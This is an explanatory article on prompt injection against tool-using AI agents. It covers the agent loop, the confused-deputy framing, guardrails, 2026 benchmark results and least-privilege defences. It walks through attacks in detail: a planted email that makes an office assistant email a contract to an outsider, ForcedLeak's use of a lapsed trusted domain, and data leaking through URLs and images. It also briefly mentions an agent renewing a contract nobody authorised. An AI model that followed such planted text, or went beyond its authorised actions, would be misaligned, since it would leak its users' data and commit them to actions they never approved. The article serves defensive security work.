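# Untrusted content and AI agents: limiting what a system can do as well as what it writes

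## How outside text can take control of an AI assistant

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is complete. Companies now sell agents that read a person's email, search their files, open web pages and send messages for them. Much of what these agents read comes from people their users have never met. Anyone who knows a user's email address can send a message that the agent handling the inbox will read, and anyone who runs a website can publish text for a visiting agent to read.

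Untrusted content is any text or image the agent reads that neither its user nor its operator (the organisation that set the agent up) wrote or vouched for. A language model takes instructions in ordinary language, which untrusted content can also contain, so a sentence in a stranger's email can change what the agent does next. Text that makes a model depart from what its user or operator asked is called prompt injection. Criminals already use it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both AI assistants and their users.

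### The agent loop

An imaginary office assistant has four tools. Its read_mail tool fetches messages from the inbox, search_files looks through the company's documents, open_url loads a web page, and send_mail sends a message from the user's account. A purchasing manager asks the assistant to summarise today's mail about the supplier contract and confirm Thursday's meeting with the supplier.

The next steps follow a pattern that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant can use the same pattern.

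1. The agent software builds a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. It holds the operator's standing instructions, a description of the four tools and the manager's request.
2. The software turns the prompt into tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model produces new tokens in reply.
3. The reply is either a final message to the manager or a tool call, meaning a structured request such as read_mail with today's date. The model can't fetch anything itself. It writes the request, and ordinary software acts on it.
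4. The software adds the result, here the text of the morning's messages, to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The model replies with another tool call, perhaps send_mail with the supplier's address and a line confirming Thursday, or with the finished summary, which ends the loop.

Each new prompt in Codex contains the previous one unchanged, with the latest result added at the end. Bolin explains that this saves time because the provider can reuse earlier computation. It also matters for security, because anything a tool call brings in stays in the prompt for the later steps of the task. The next request includes the conversation history too, so that text can still be there when the manager asks for something unrelated.

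### One stream of tokens

By step 4, the prompt contains text from the operator, the manager, the supplier and anyone else who sent mail that morning. The model receives it all as one sequence of numbers, so it can't tell the writers apart as easily as a human secretary could.

The software puts markers into the sequence of tokens the model reads to show where the user's words and a tool's output begin, and developers train their models to give the user more weight than the tool output. But the markers are tokens like the rest, and the model has learned this ranking without any code to enforce it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how reliably models identify the source of text from its markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which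 marker had been used. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could only pick up the effect of the marker. When they then gave the models text that sounded like a user but carried the marker for tool output, the classifier mostly identified it as user text.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. When they reworded one type of attack to remove its imitative style but keep its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which a stranger writing an email can control.

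### Direct and indirect injection

The AI security company Preamble found the problem in OpenAI's GPT-3 model and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The problem became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted an example of his own. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, and the passage was an order to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain trick directions. A day after Goodside's first post, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

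Those examples are direct prompt injection, in which the person typing is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives inside content that the agent reads, and the attacker may have no access to the system. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They listed several ways the text could reach a system: a web page that a search will turn up, an email to the target, a snippet that the user copies and pastes without reading closely, or an image. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that can read email, access personal data and send mail, like the office assistant above.

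The two forms also differ in who they harm. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its classification of attacks on AI that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's own user, who has done nothing wrong and may never see the injected text.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the job requirements. One candidate has added hidden text to their CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The model may treat that text as an instruction, even though the recruiter meant the CV only as material to assess.

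### Why the cure for databases does not carry over

The CV case resembles a much older flaw, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into a half-written line of SQL, so a visitor who types SQL where a username belongs can make the database delete a table.

Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command with a placeholder for the username, which they pass separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a value to look up and never runs it as a command.

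In 2022, Willison hoped language models would get separate slots for instructions and data. One version of GPT-3 already had a field for each, but a reader pointed out that injection through the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that separating the two was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and values by different mechanisms, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a continuation from all the text before it, and no mechanism inside it separates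 instructions from documents. Developers can train a model to prefer real instructions or mark which text is data, but these methods add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it built in.

This argument is about how current models work, and it does not prove that nobody will ever do better. David C writes that there is a "good chance" the problem will never have a proper fix, and he accepts that marking and training make attacks harder. In the agent tests by Ye and colleagues, a plain injected command succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model, though cleverer attacks succeeded far more often against the same models. Unlike a parameterised query, which is guaranteed to work for every possible input, training only reduces how often attacks succeed, and an attacker can try to raise that rate by rewording the email and sending it again.

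### The confused deputy

If prompt injection can't be fixed the way database injection can, engineers need another way to think about it. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

The idea goes back to 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had permission to write in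 that directory, the operating system let it write to the billing file, and the billing information was lost.

Although no single part of that system was faulty, the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was to pass the permission along with the request. A customer who wants output in a file hands over the right to write to that file, which is possible only if the customer has that right.

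The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the manager's access to mail and files and strangers can put requests in the text it reads. Hardy's engineers could rewrite the compiler to use the right authority for each write. But a model produces each tool call from the whole prompt, with no reliable record of whose words prompted it. That is why the word "inherently" applies, and why David C advises limiting the damage a manipulated model can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is still too high.

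### Sources and sinks

Engineers look for where damage could happen by tracing sources and sinks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines a source as a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both a source and a sink. For example, a model that reads hostile email and can only write a summary may mislead its reader, but it cannot send a document to anyone.

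| Tool | How an outsider could use it as a source | What harm it could do as a sink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| read_mail | Anyone with the address can write to the inbox | Little by itself, though it brings private mail into the prompt |
| search_files | Some files, such as a supplier's draft, came from outside | Little by itself, though it brings private documents into the prompt |
| open_url | The owner of a page controls its text | The web address can carry private data to the site's owner |
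| send_mail | Hardly at all | It can carry anything in the prompt to any recipient |

Loading a page with open_url can send private data to the site's server, because the requested address can contain that data. This surprises people, since loading a page feels like reading.

When the manager's request is run again with no guard in place, the assistant calls read_mail, and the software adds the morning's messages to the prompt. Two are from the supplier, one about a change to the payment terms and one proposing ten o'clock on Thursday. Another, from an address nobody at the company knows, reads like a routine note about the contract and includes a request to send the current version to an outside address.

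The model next writes a search_files call for the contract, which looks normal because the task concerns the contract. The software runs the search and adds the document to the prompt. The model then writes a send_mail call with the outside address as the recipient and the contract in the body. The software checks that the address is well formed and that the manager's account has permission to send mail. Both checks pass, so the software sends the message. The assistant then confirms Thursday's meeting and writes an accurate summary of the payment terms. The manager sees two finished tasks and has no particular reason to look in the sent folder.

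Outside text can take control of an AI assistant without anyone breaking into a system. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of 2026 teaching slides, describes a case in which the user had mail fetched and summarized, and made no mistake in doing so. The slides add that a disclosure can't be undone, whereas a deleted file can be restored from a backup.

Instructions planted in outside text sometimes work on real models. OpenAI describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as a follow-up on restructuring paperwork and told the assistant it had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside service. In testing against ChatGPT, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. Newer models may well resist that particular message. OpenAI concludes that the best attacks now resemble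 the tricks fraudsters use on office staff, and that filters on incoming text usually miss them.

### What outside text may and may not do

The stranger's email contained a request for the contract, and that fact might well belong in the assistant's summary. But the email also caused the contract to leave the company, which the stranger had no authority to make happen. Untrusted content may inform an answer, but it may not grant authority. The authority to have an action carried out, decide who receives what, or expand what the assistant is allowed to do comes from the operator and the user.

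Model developers broadly agree that an assistant should not treat outside text as instructions to obey. OpenAI's first published rules for its models, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as "information rather than instructions to follow". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models uses "principals" only for those whose instructions carry weight, and distinguishes them from third parties in a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later edition of its rules, gives the example of a user who pastes in a web article that ends with an instruction to search the user's mail and forward the results to an outsider. Under these rules, the assistant should help with the article, point out the odd line, and send nothing unless the user asks again.

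These documents describe how a model ought to behave, but a model that usually complies can still become a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority. The principle also gets harder to apply when a user gives a document authority. If the manager tells the assistant to follow the steps on an internal web page, the page now has some authority, and so does anyone who has tampered with it. Even the Thursday meeting raises this problem, because the manager authorised a confirmation but the time came from the supplier's email.

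One strict answer, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule would have stopped the office assistant from sending out the contract, but it would also have stopped it from confirming the meeting, because a stranger has no right to send mail from the manager's account. The Record notes that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

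## Why checking text does not protect a system that acts

Most developers first try to control the text that goes into and comes out of the model, which is a milder step than cutting an assistant's privileges to those of a stranger. These methods reduce attacks, in some tests by a great deal. But in the contract example, the harm came from sending a message outside the company, and nothing was wrong with the message's wording.

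An output guardrail checks the content of the words or images a model produces. It might stop an assistant from printing abuse or directions for making a weapon. An action guardrail limits or checks what a system may do outside the conversation, whatever the model has written. For example, a rule might allow send_mail to reach only addresses inside the company.

### Defences that work on text

Developers have five common ways of working on the text, and often use several at once.

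Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests by showing it many examples of such requests with suitable refusals. It is aimed mainly at users who ask for something dangerous. The stranger's email asked for a copy of a contract, a routine office request, so its content gave the model little reason to refuse.

Output moderation adds a second program, often another model, that checks the first one's output and blocks forbidden categories of text. In the office assistant's case, it would have checked a supplier contract and let it through, because the contract was not in a forbidden category.

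The software marks outside text as data before the model runs. It puts delimiters around each email, and the operator uses standing instructions to tell the model not to obey anything between them. Google's Díaz, Kern and Olive recommend this kind of separation in a security framework, but acknowledge that current models don't provide it rigorously. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, objects that the recommendation implies a solution that does not exist.

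Developers can also train the model to give the user's instructions priority over anything it reads. OpenAI now automates much of this work with GPT-Red, a model built to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for finding prompts that made a defending model break higher-priority instructions, then used those attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6.

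Finally, a classifier can scan incoming content and flag likely injections before the agent reads them. Some companies sell this as an "AI firewall".

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly points out that marking, training and classifiers all try to stop the model from being fooled. If they fail, the assistant has the same powers as before. The article recommends keeping these defences but making the security decision when the agent proposes an action. That decision depends on whether the user's organisation permits the action, so nobody has to work out why the model proposed it.

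### Recipient, authority and sequence

The same sentence can be routine in one message and a serious breach in another. Each row below shows the same words in different circumstances.

| Text | Harmless case | Harmful case | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The current contract is attached." | The assistant sends it to a colleague in the legal department | The assistant sends it to an unknown outside address | Recipient |
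| "Send the contract to our auditors at this address." | The manager types it | A stranger writes it in an email | Authority |
| "Our ceiling was £40,000." | The supplier receives it after signing | The supplier receives it during the price negotiation | Sequence |

A program that checks only the wording has to give the same answer for both cases in each row. If it blocks the sentence, the assistant can't do ordinary work, and if it allows the sentence, the breach succeeds.

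An agent can take the wrong action even without an attacker. In an example from the Google framework, a user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports tests in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. With no special instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate for leaking data was 4.3%.

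Each tool call in the attack on the office assistant was routine. The calls were dangerous because the assistant made them in that order after a stranger's text had entered the prompt. A moderator that reads only the final message cannot check the steps that led to it.

Developers could give the moderator the recipient, the user's original request and the earlier tool calls. It would then be judging an action, and it would probably catch the stranger's address. But if the moderator is a language model and reads the same email, the email can mislead it too. That is why O'Reilly's article recommends that ordinary code make the final check.

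An action guardrail can also fail, even when it checks the recipient's name. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed a flaw they called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. They had put instructions in the description field of a web form for sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process that enquiry, and the agent then carried out both the employee's request and the planted instructions. O'Reilly's article reports that the agent sent customer data to a web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The domain's registration had lapsed, but nobody had updated the list, and the researchers had bought the domain for about five dollars.

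### When showing an answer is also an action

Displaying a model's answer can itself trigger an action. When an answer includes the web address of an image, chat software often loads the image automatically, so the user's device or the provider's server sends a request to that address. As with open_url, any private data in the address reaches the site's owner. This happens as soon as the answer appears, without a click from the user or a tool call from the agent.

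Google's framework asks developers to check any addresses in an answer before the software displays it. The same applies wherever else software acts on text. Some assistants save short notes about a user for later conversations, and the framework warns that a false "fact" from a malicious document could influence unrelated tasks long afterwards. For security purposes, text counts as an action whenever a program will do more with it than show it to a person.

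### Why attacks are hard to recognise

Early prompt injections were often blunt orders to ignore previous instructions, and a classifier can be trained to detect them. Newer attacks resemble fraud. OpenAI calls them social engineering, and argued in March 2026 that recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. Classifiers often lack the context needed to recognise these attacks.

The 2025 restructuring email, which worked half the time in OpenAI's testing, shows what that context would be. It opened with a pleasantry and a reference to a meeting the previous Thursday. Several of the tasks it listed were ordinary, such as finalising job descriptions and checking budgets with Finance. Its author presented the harmful task, sending out an employee's details, as a compliance step.

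A classifier would need information that isn't in the email to identify it as an attack: whether the meeting took place, whether the company uses that compliance service, and whether the sender had any right to authorise its use. An honest colleague could write a very similar email, and a filter strict enough to block the attack would probably block that email too.

The 50% figure comes from one email and one user request, so it is not an estimate of how often such attacks work in general. OpenAI writes that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because training makes the agent refuse, and its argument is about the attacks that this training does not stop.

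OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie about a missing payment and some may make threats, so the employer expects its staff to be misled sometimes. It trains them to notice, and it also uses software to cap the refunds they can give, which works even when a worker believes a false story.

### How developers measure resistance

Testing an agent against injection requires checking what it does as well as reading its replies. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich released in 2024, gives an agent simulated tools for office work, messaging, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or finding an appointment, and 629 security tests that combine a task with an attacker's goal hidden in something the agent will read. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts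 to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded.

The two main measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with a defence in place. AgentDojo measures utility both with and without an attack under way. Developers need both measures, because an agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero but can't complete tasks that require reading email. Both can also be high at once. In the contract example, the manager received an accurate summary and a confirmed meeting, so that run would count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

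Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar test for an agent that reads email. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the planted instructions and discloses sensitive information, and fails if the agent only summarises the message as the user asked. Google generates the malicious emails with automated attackers that refine each version based on the agent's response, because weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

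The choice of attacker affects a test's result more than almost anything else. A fixed test uses a set list of attacks, often ones that worked on older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. A model can do very well on a fixed list because its developers trained it on similar examples, so a high score is weak evidence that it will resist an attack written to get around that training. Researchers have used adaptive attacks to defeat many published text-level defences.

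Developers have moved unevenly towards adaptive testing, in which the attacker rewrites its attempts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against its Gemini models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its safety document gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. VentureBeat contrasted this with Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 a month later, which covered four kinds of use and included an adaptive attacker. In July, OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had outgrown the commonly used tests, and by September it had replaced its older injection tests with GPT-Red's attacks.

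### Results from 2026

OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection results separately. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The larger GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. The table subtracts these scores from 100% to give the attack success rate.

| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attack success rate |
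| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, average per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attack collection, at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attack collection, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
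| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser test, per attempt, without extra safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's browser test, per attempt, with extra safeguards | 0.5% |

These rows don't form a ranking, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different attackers and tasks, and a rate over 15 attempts will be higher than a rate for one. The Claude results are for a model that reasons at length before acting. VentureBeat reports that with that reasoning switched off and the safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

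The two Astra rows come from different tests. OpenAI trained Astra with attacks from GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red, so a low rate was likely. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests, in which people try to make agents steal data, destroy it or move money. Its figure of 8.5% over 15 attempts corresponds to roughly 0.6% per attempt if every attempt has the same chance of success, which is still low but about three times OpenAI's figure. The attacks date from contests in early 2026, before Astra's release in September, so nobody wrote them to target Astra.

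Anthropic's newer models have also done well on outside tests. Anthropic reported in the June 2026 safety document for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. The security vendor PromptArmor offers some indirect evidence about Google's late-2026 models. It says that *FrontierBreach*, its test built around long business tasks, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. If its statement is right, Gemini 4 Carbon withstood every other known test, but an attacker who designed new attacks still got through.

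None of these percentages is the chance that a real company will be breached. TechRepublic makes this point about the GPT-5.6 results, which count attempts in OpenAI's test environments. Most email contains no attack, and most real attackers are less capable than GPT-Red. But an attacker who wants a particular company's contracts can send more than one malicious email.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

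Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Here is the same calculation for some of the rates above.

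| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A failure rate of 0.21% would be excellent for most software features, but it can be too high for security. An attacker chooses when to try and may need only one success, such as leaking a single contract.

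Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, that rate would make at least one success within 200 attempts practically certain. The measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

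The likely explanation is that success rates vary widely between situations, which an average doesn't show. If an attack works 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half, its average success rate is 1%. With 100 attempts in each situation, it would succeed at least once in 43% of them. If it worked 1% of the time everywhere, that figure would be 63%. Success also varies between attackers. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 people had any success. The 2.8% is not a prompt injection rate, because Gray Swan's contests collect both prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model.

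An attacker who adapts also has better odds, because they learn from each failure and their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. OpenAI built such an attacker, an automated one, to test its Atlas browser. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that it found strategies human testers had missed. It could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. A real attacker usually gets less feedback than a company's test system, and the defender may notice and block a run of strange emails. But anyone can subscribe to a widely sold assistant and practise on their own account, where the victim cannot notice.

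The formula is best used as a warning about small percentages. It can't predict when a particular office will lose a document.

### What better models can and can't do

There is a good case for continuing to improve text-level defences. On OpenAI's indirect tests, the attack success rate fell within a few months from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. One technique succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, the rate fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. However, newer models do not always do better. On OpenAI's older connector test, GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3% of attacks, while GPT-5.4 had resisted 99.8%.

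OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. That seems plausible. Experienced staff are harder to fool than new ones, and a model could check a suspicious request against far more correspondence than a person has time to read. But companies put spending limits on experienced staff too. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams.

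People disagree about how useful defences are when they can't guarantee protection. Willison doubts that they add much to a security strategy, since a determined attacker will find what they miss. Google considers such defences inadequate alone for critical or irreversible actions, and its framework uses them alongside fixed rules. Google's position seems better for an office assistant. If training and classifiers stop most attacks, the fixed rules have fewer bad actions to block, and fewer attacks will reach any gaps in the rules.

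Some harms also involve no forbidden action. Suppose a supplier hides text in an email that makes the assistant report the old payment terms instead of the new ones. The assistant reads the email and writes a summary, as the manager asked. A limit on recipients or a ban on outside addresses would not prevent this, because nothing leaves the company. It could help to use a model that ignores the hidden text, a classifier that finds it, or a second check of the summary against the original email. If all of those fail and the manager approves a payment on the wrong terms, a real person will have authorized it.

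## Giving the assistant fewer powers

An assistant with no send_mail tool can't email a contract to a stranger, however convincing the stranger's message is. The operator sets this limit before the assistant reads anything, so it works even if nobody recognises the attack. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its current task needs.

Engineers have known this principle for decades but rarely manage to follow it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a survey of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Agents add another problem because the model chooses which tool to use. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than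 30% of cases when a more limited one would have been enough.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines two ways to improve how a model chooses tools. An operator can add standing instructions to prefer tools with few privileges, or a developer can train the model to use extra privileges only as a last resort. Both could make the model less likely to choose an overly powerful tool by mistake. But the powerful tool remains available, and an injected instruction may still get the model to use it.

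### Limits set in advance

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, on Android Developers, advises app makers not to give a model web browsing or email if it doesn't need them, and to prefer single-purpose tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as its standing authority, and argues for exposing risky ones only when the task requires them and the agent has authorisation. If the purchasing manager asks only for a summary, the office assistant can run without send_mail.

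Operators can also let an assistant read data without letting it write or send any. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a widely used list of security risks, describes a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages. Its developer chose a plugin that can also send them, so a malicious email can make the assistant search the inbox and forward what it finds. OWASP recommends a plugin that can only read mail, along with narrower permissions on the account. With those permissions, the mail server will refuse to send messages even if the plugin has a sending function that nobody noticed.

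Those permissions depend on the credential, which is the key or token the assistant's software presents to the mail server. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), each task gets a token tied to the agent and the user who started it. The software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each intended for one resource and one action. The office assistant might receive permission to read the contract folder for ten minutes. Short lifetimes help because stopping a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds.

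Some tasks need no credentials. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode that lets its agent use websites without access to the user's accounts. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) calls this mode "very smart" and is much more worried about logged-in agents. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommends logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Adding ingredients to a shopping cart, for example, is generally safer than reviewing a user's emails and taking whatever action seems necessary.

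Someone still has to decide what a task needs. Software can work this out from the wording of a request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. It is safer to set the permissions from the manager's own request before the assistant opens any mail. Besides limiting the list of tools, the permissions can restrict which files and recipients the assistant may name, how much data a tool returns, and how much authority a helper agent receives. Checks on individual calls can then catch misuse that these limits allow.

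When an agent needs a power, capping it can limit the damage. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that anyone who steals them gains little. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should enforce any threshold on payments.

Agents can run code in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and, ideally, no access to the network. A script that compares two versions of the contract doesn't need the internet, and without it the script can't send either version anywhere. But a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing its tools. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that an agent with secrets and internet access can still leak the secrets from inside a sandbox.

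Sandboxes can also have gaps that their designers don't know about. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had a hidden route to the public internet. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously.

### How much a deceived agent can lose

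David C suggests estimating the impact of a prompt injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. OpenAI uses a similar measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Either can give an upper limit on the expected loss.

Let p be the probability that an attacker takes control of the agent during some period, and let M be the worst loss that the permitted actions allow in that period. If nobody takes control, the loss from attacks is zero. If somebody does, the loss is at most M. Averaging the two cases gives:

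expected loss ≤ p × M

Better models and classifiers reduce p, while fewer powers reduce M.

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue up to 20 refunds a day, each of at most 50 euros. M is then 50 × 20, or 1,000 euros a day. Even if the agent acts on every false claim it reads, so that p is 1, the shop loses at most 1,000 euros a day. If attackers take control on one day in twenty, the average loss is at most 50 euros a day.

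The shop can work out M from its own settings, but p depends on what attackers try, so even very good test results leave p uncertain. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in auto mode, which decides whether to allow actions instead of constantly asking the user. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence.

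At that rate, the expected loss from a single attempt on the refund agent is at most about 4 euros. For an agent that could empty an account holding 2 million euros, it is at most about 8,000 euros. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the test. In the meantime, he plans to work on ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

The bound holds only if the payment system enforces the cap, because an attacker can try to persuade the agent to ignore a cap that exists only in its instructions. The system must also count refunds across all conversations, or an attacker could get around the limit by starting new ones. Because the cap is daily, a fraud that nobody notices for 30 days could still cost 30,000 euros. The cap also affects honest customers, since the twenty-first person owed a refund that day will have to wait for a member of staff.

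A spending limit caps the loss from a wrong payment, but a payment within the limit can still be wrong. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract.

Leaked documents are harder to value than refunds. For the office assistant, M depends on the most damaging set of messages and files it can both read and send. Limiting search_files to the contract folder reduces M considerably, even if nobody can express the difference in euros.

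### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three powers that together let an attacker trick an agent into leaking private data: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

The office assistant combines private data, untrusted content and outward communication. Its read_mail tool provides the first two, because the inbox contains both private correspondence and messages from strangers, and send_mail provides the third. The assistant would have nothing to summarise without private data, and avoiding untrusted content would mean ignoring all outside mail, including the supplier's. Willison generally finds outward communication the easiest to remove. Without send_mail, the manager would still get the summary but would have to confirm Thursday's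 meeting in person or write the email themselves.

Blocking every route for leaking data is difficult. If the operator removes send_mail, the agent can still use open_url to send private data in a web address. Willison considers the possible routes "almost limitless", since even a link for the user to click can carry data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, could send email to its own user without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these emails could contain external images, which leaked data to an outside site when the user opened the message.

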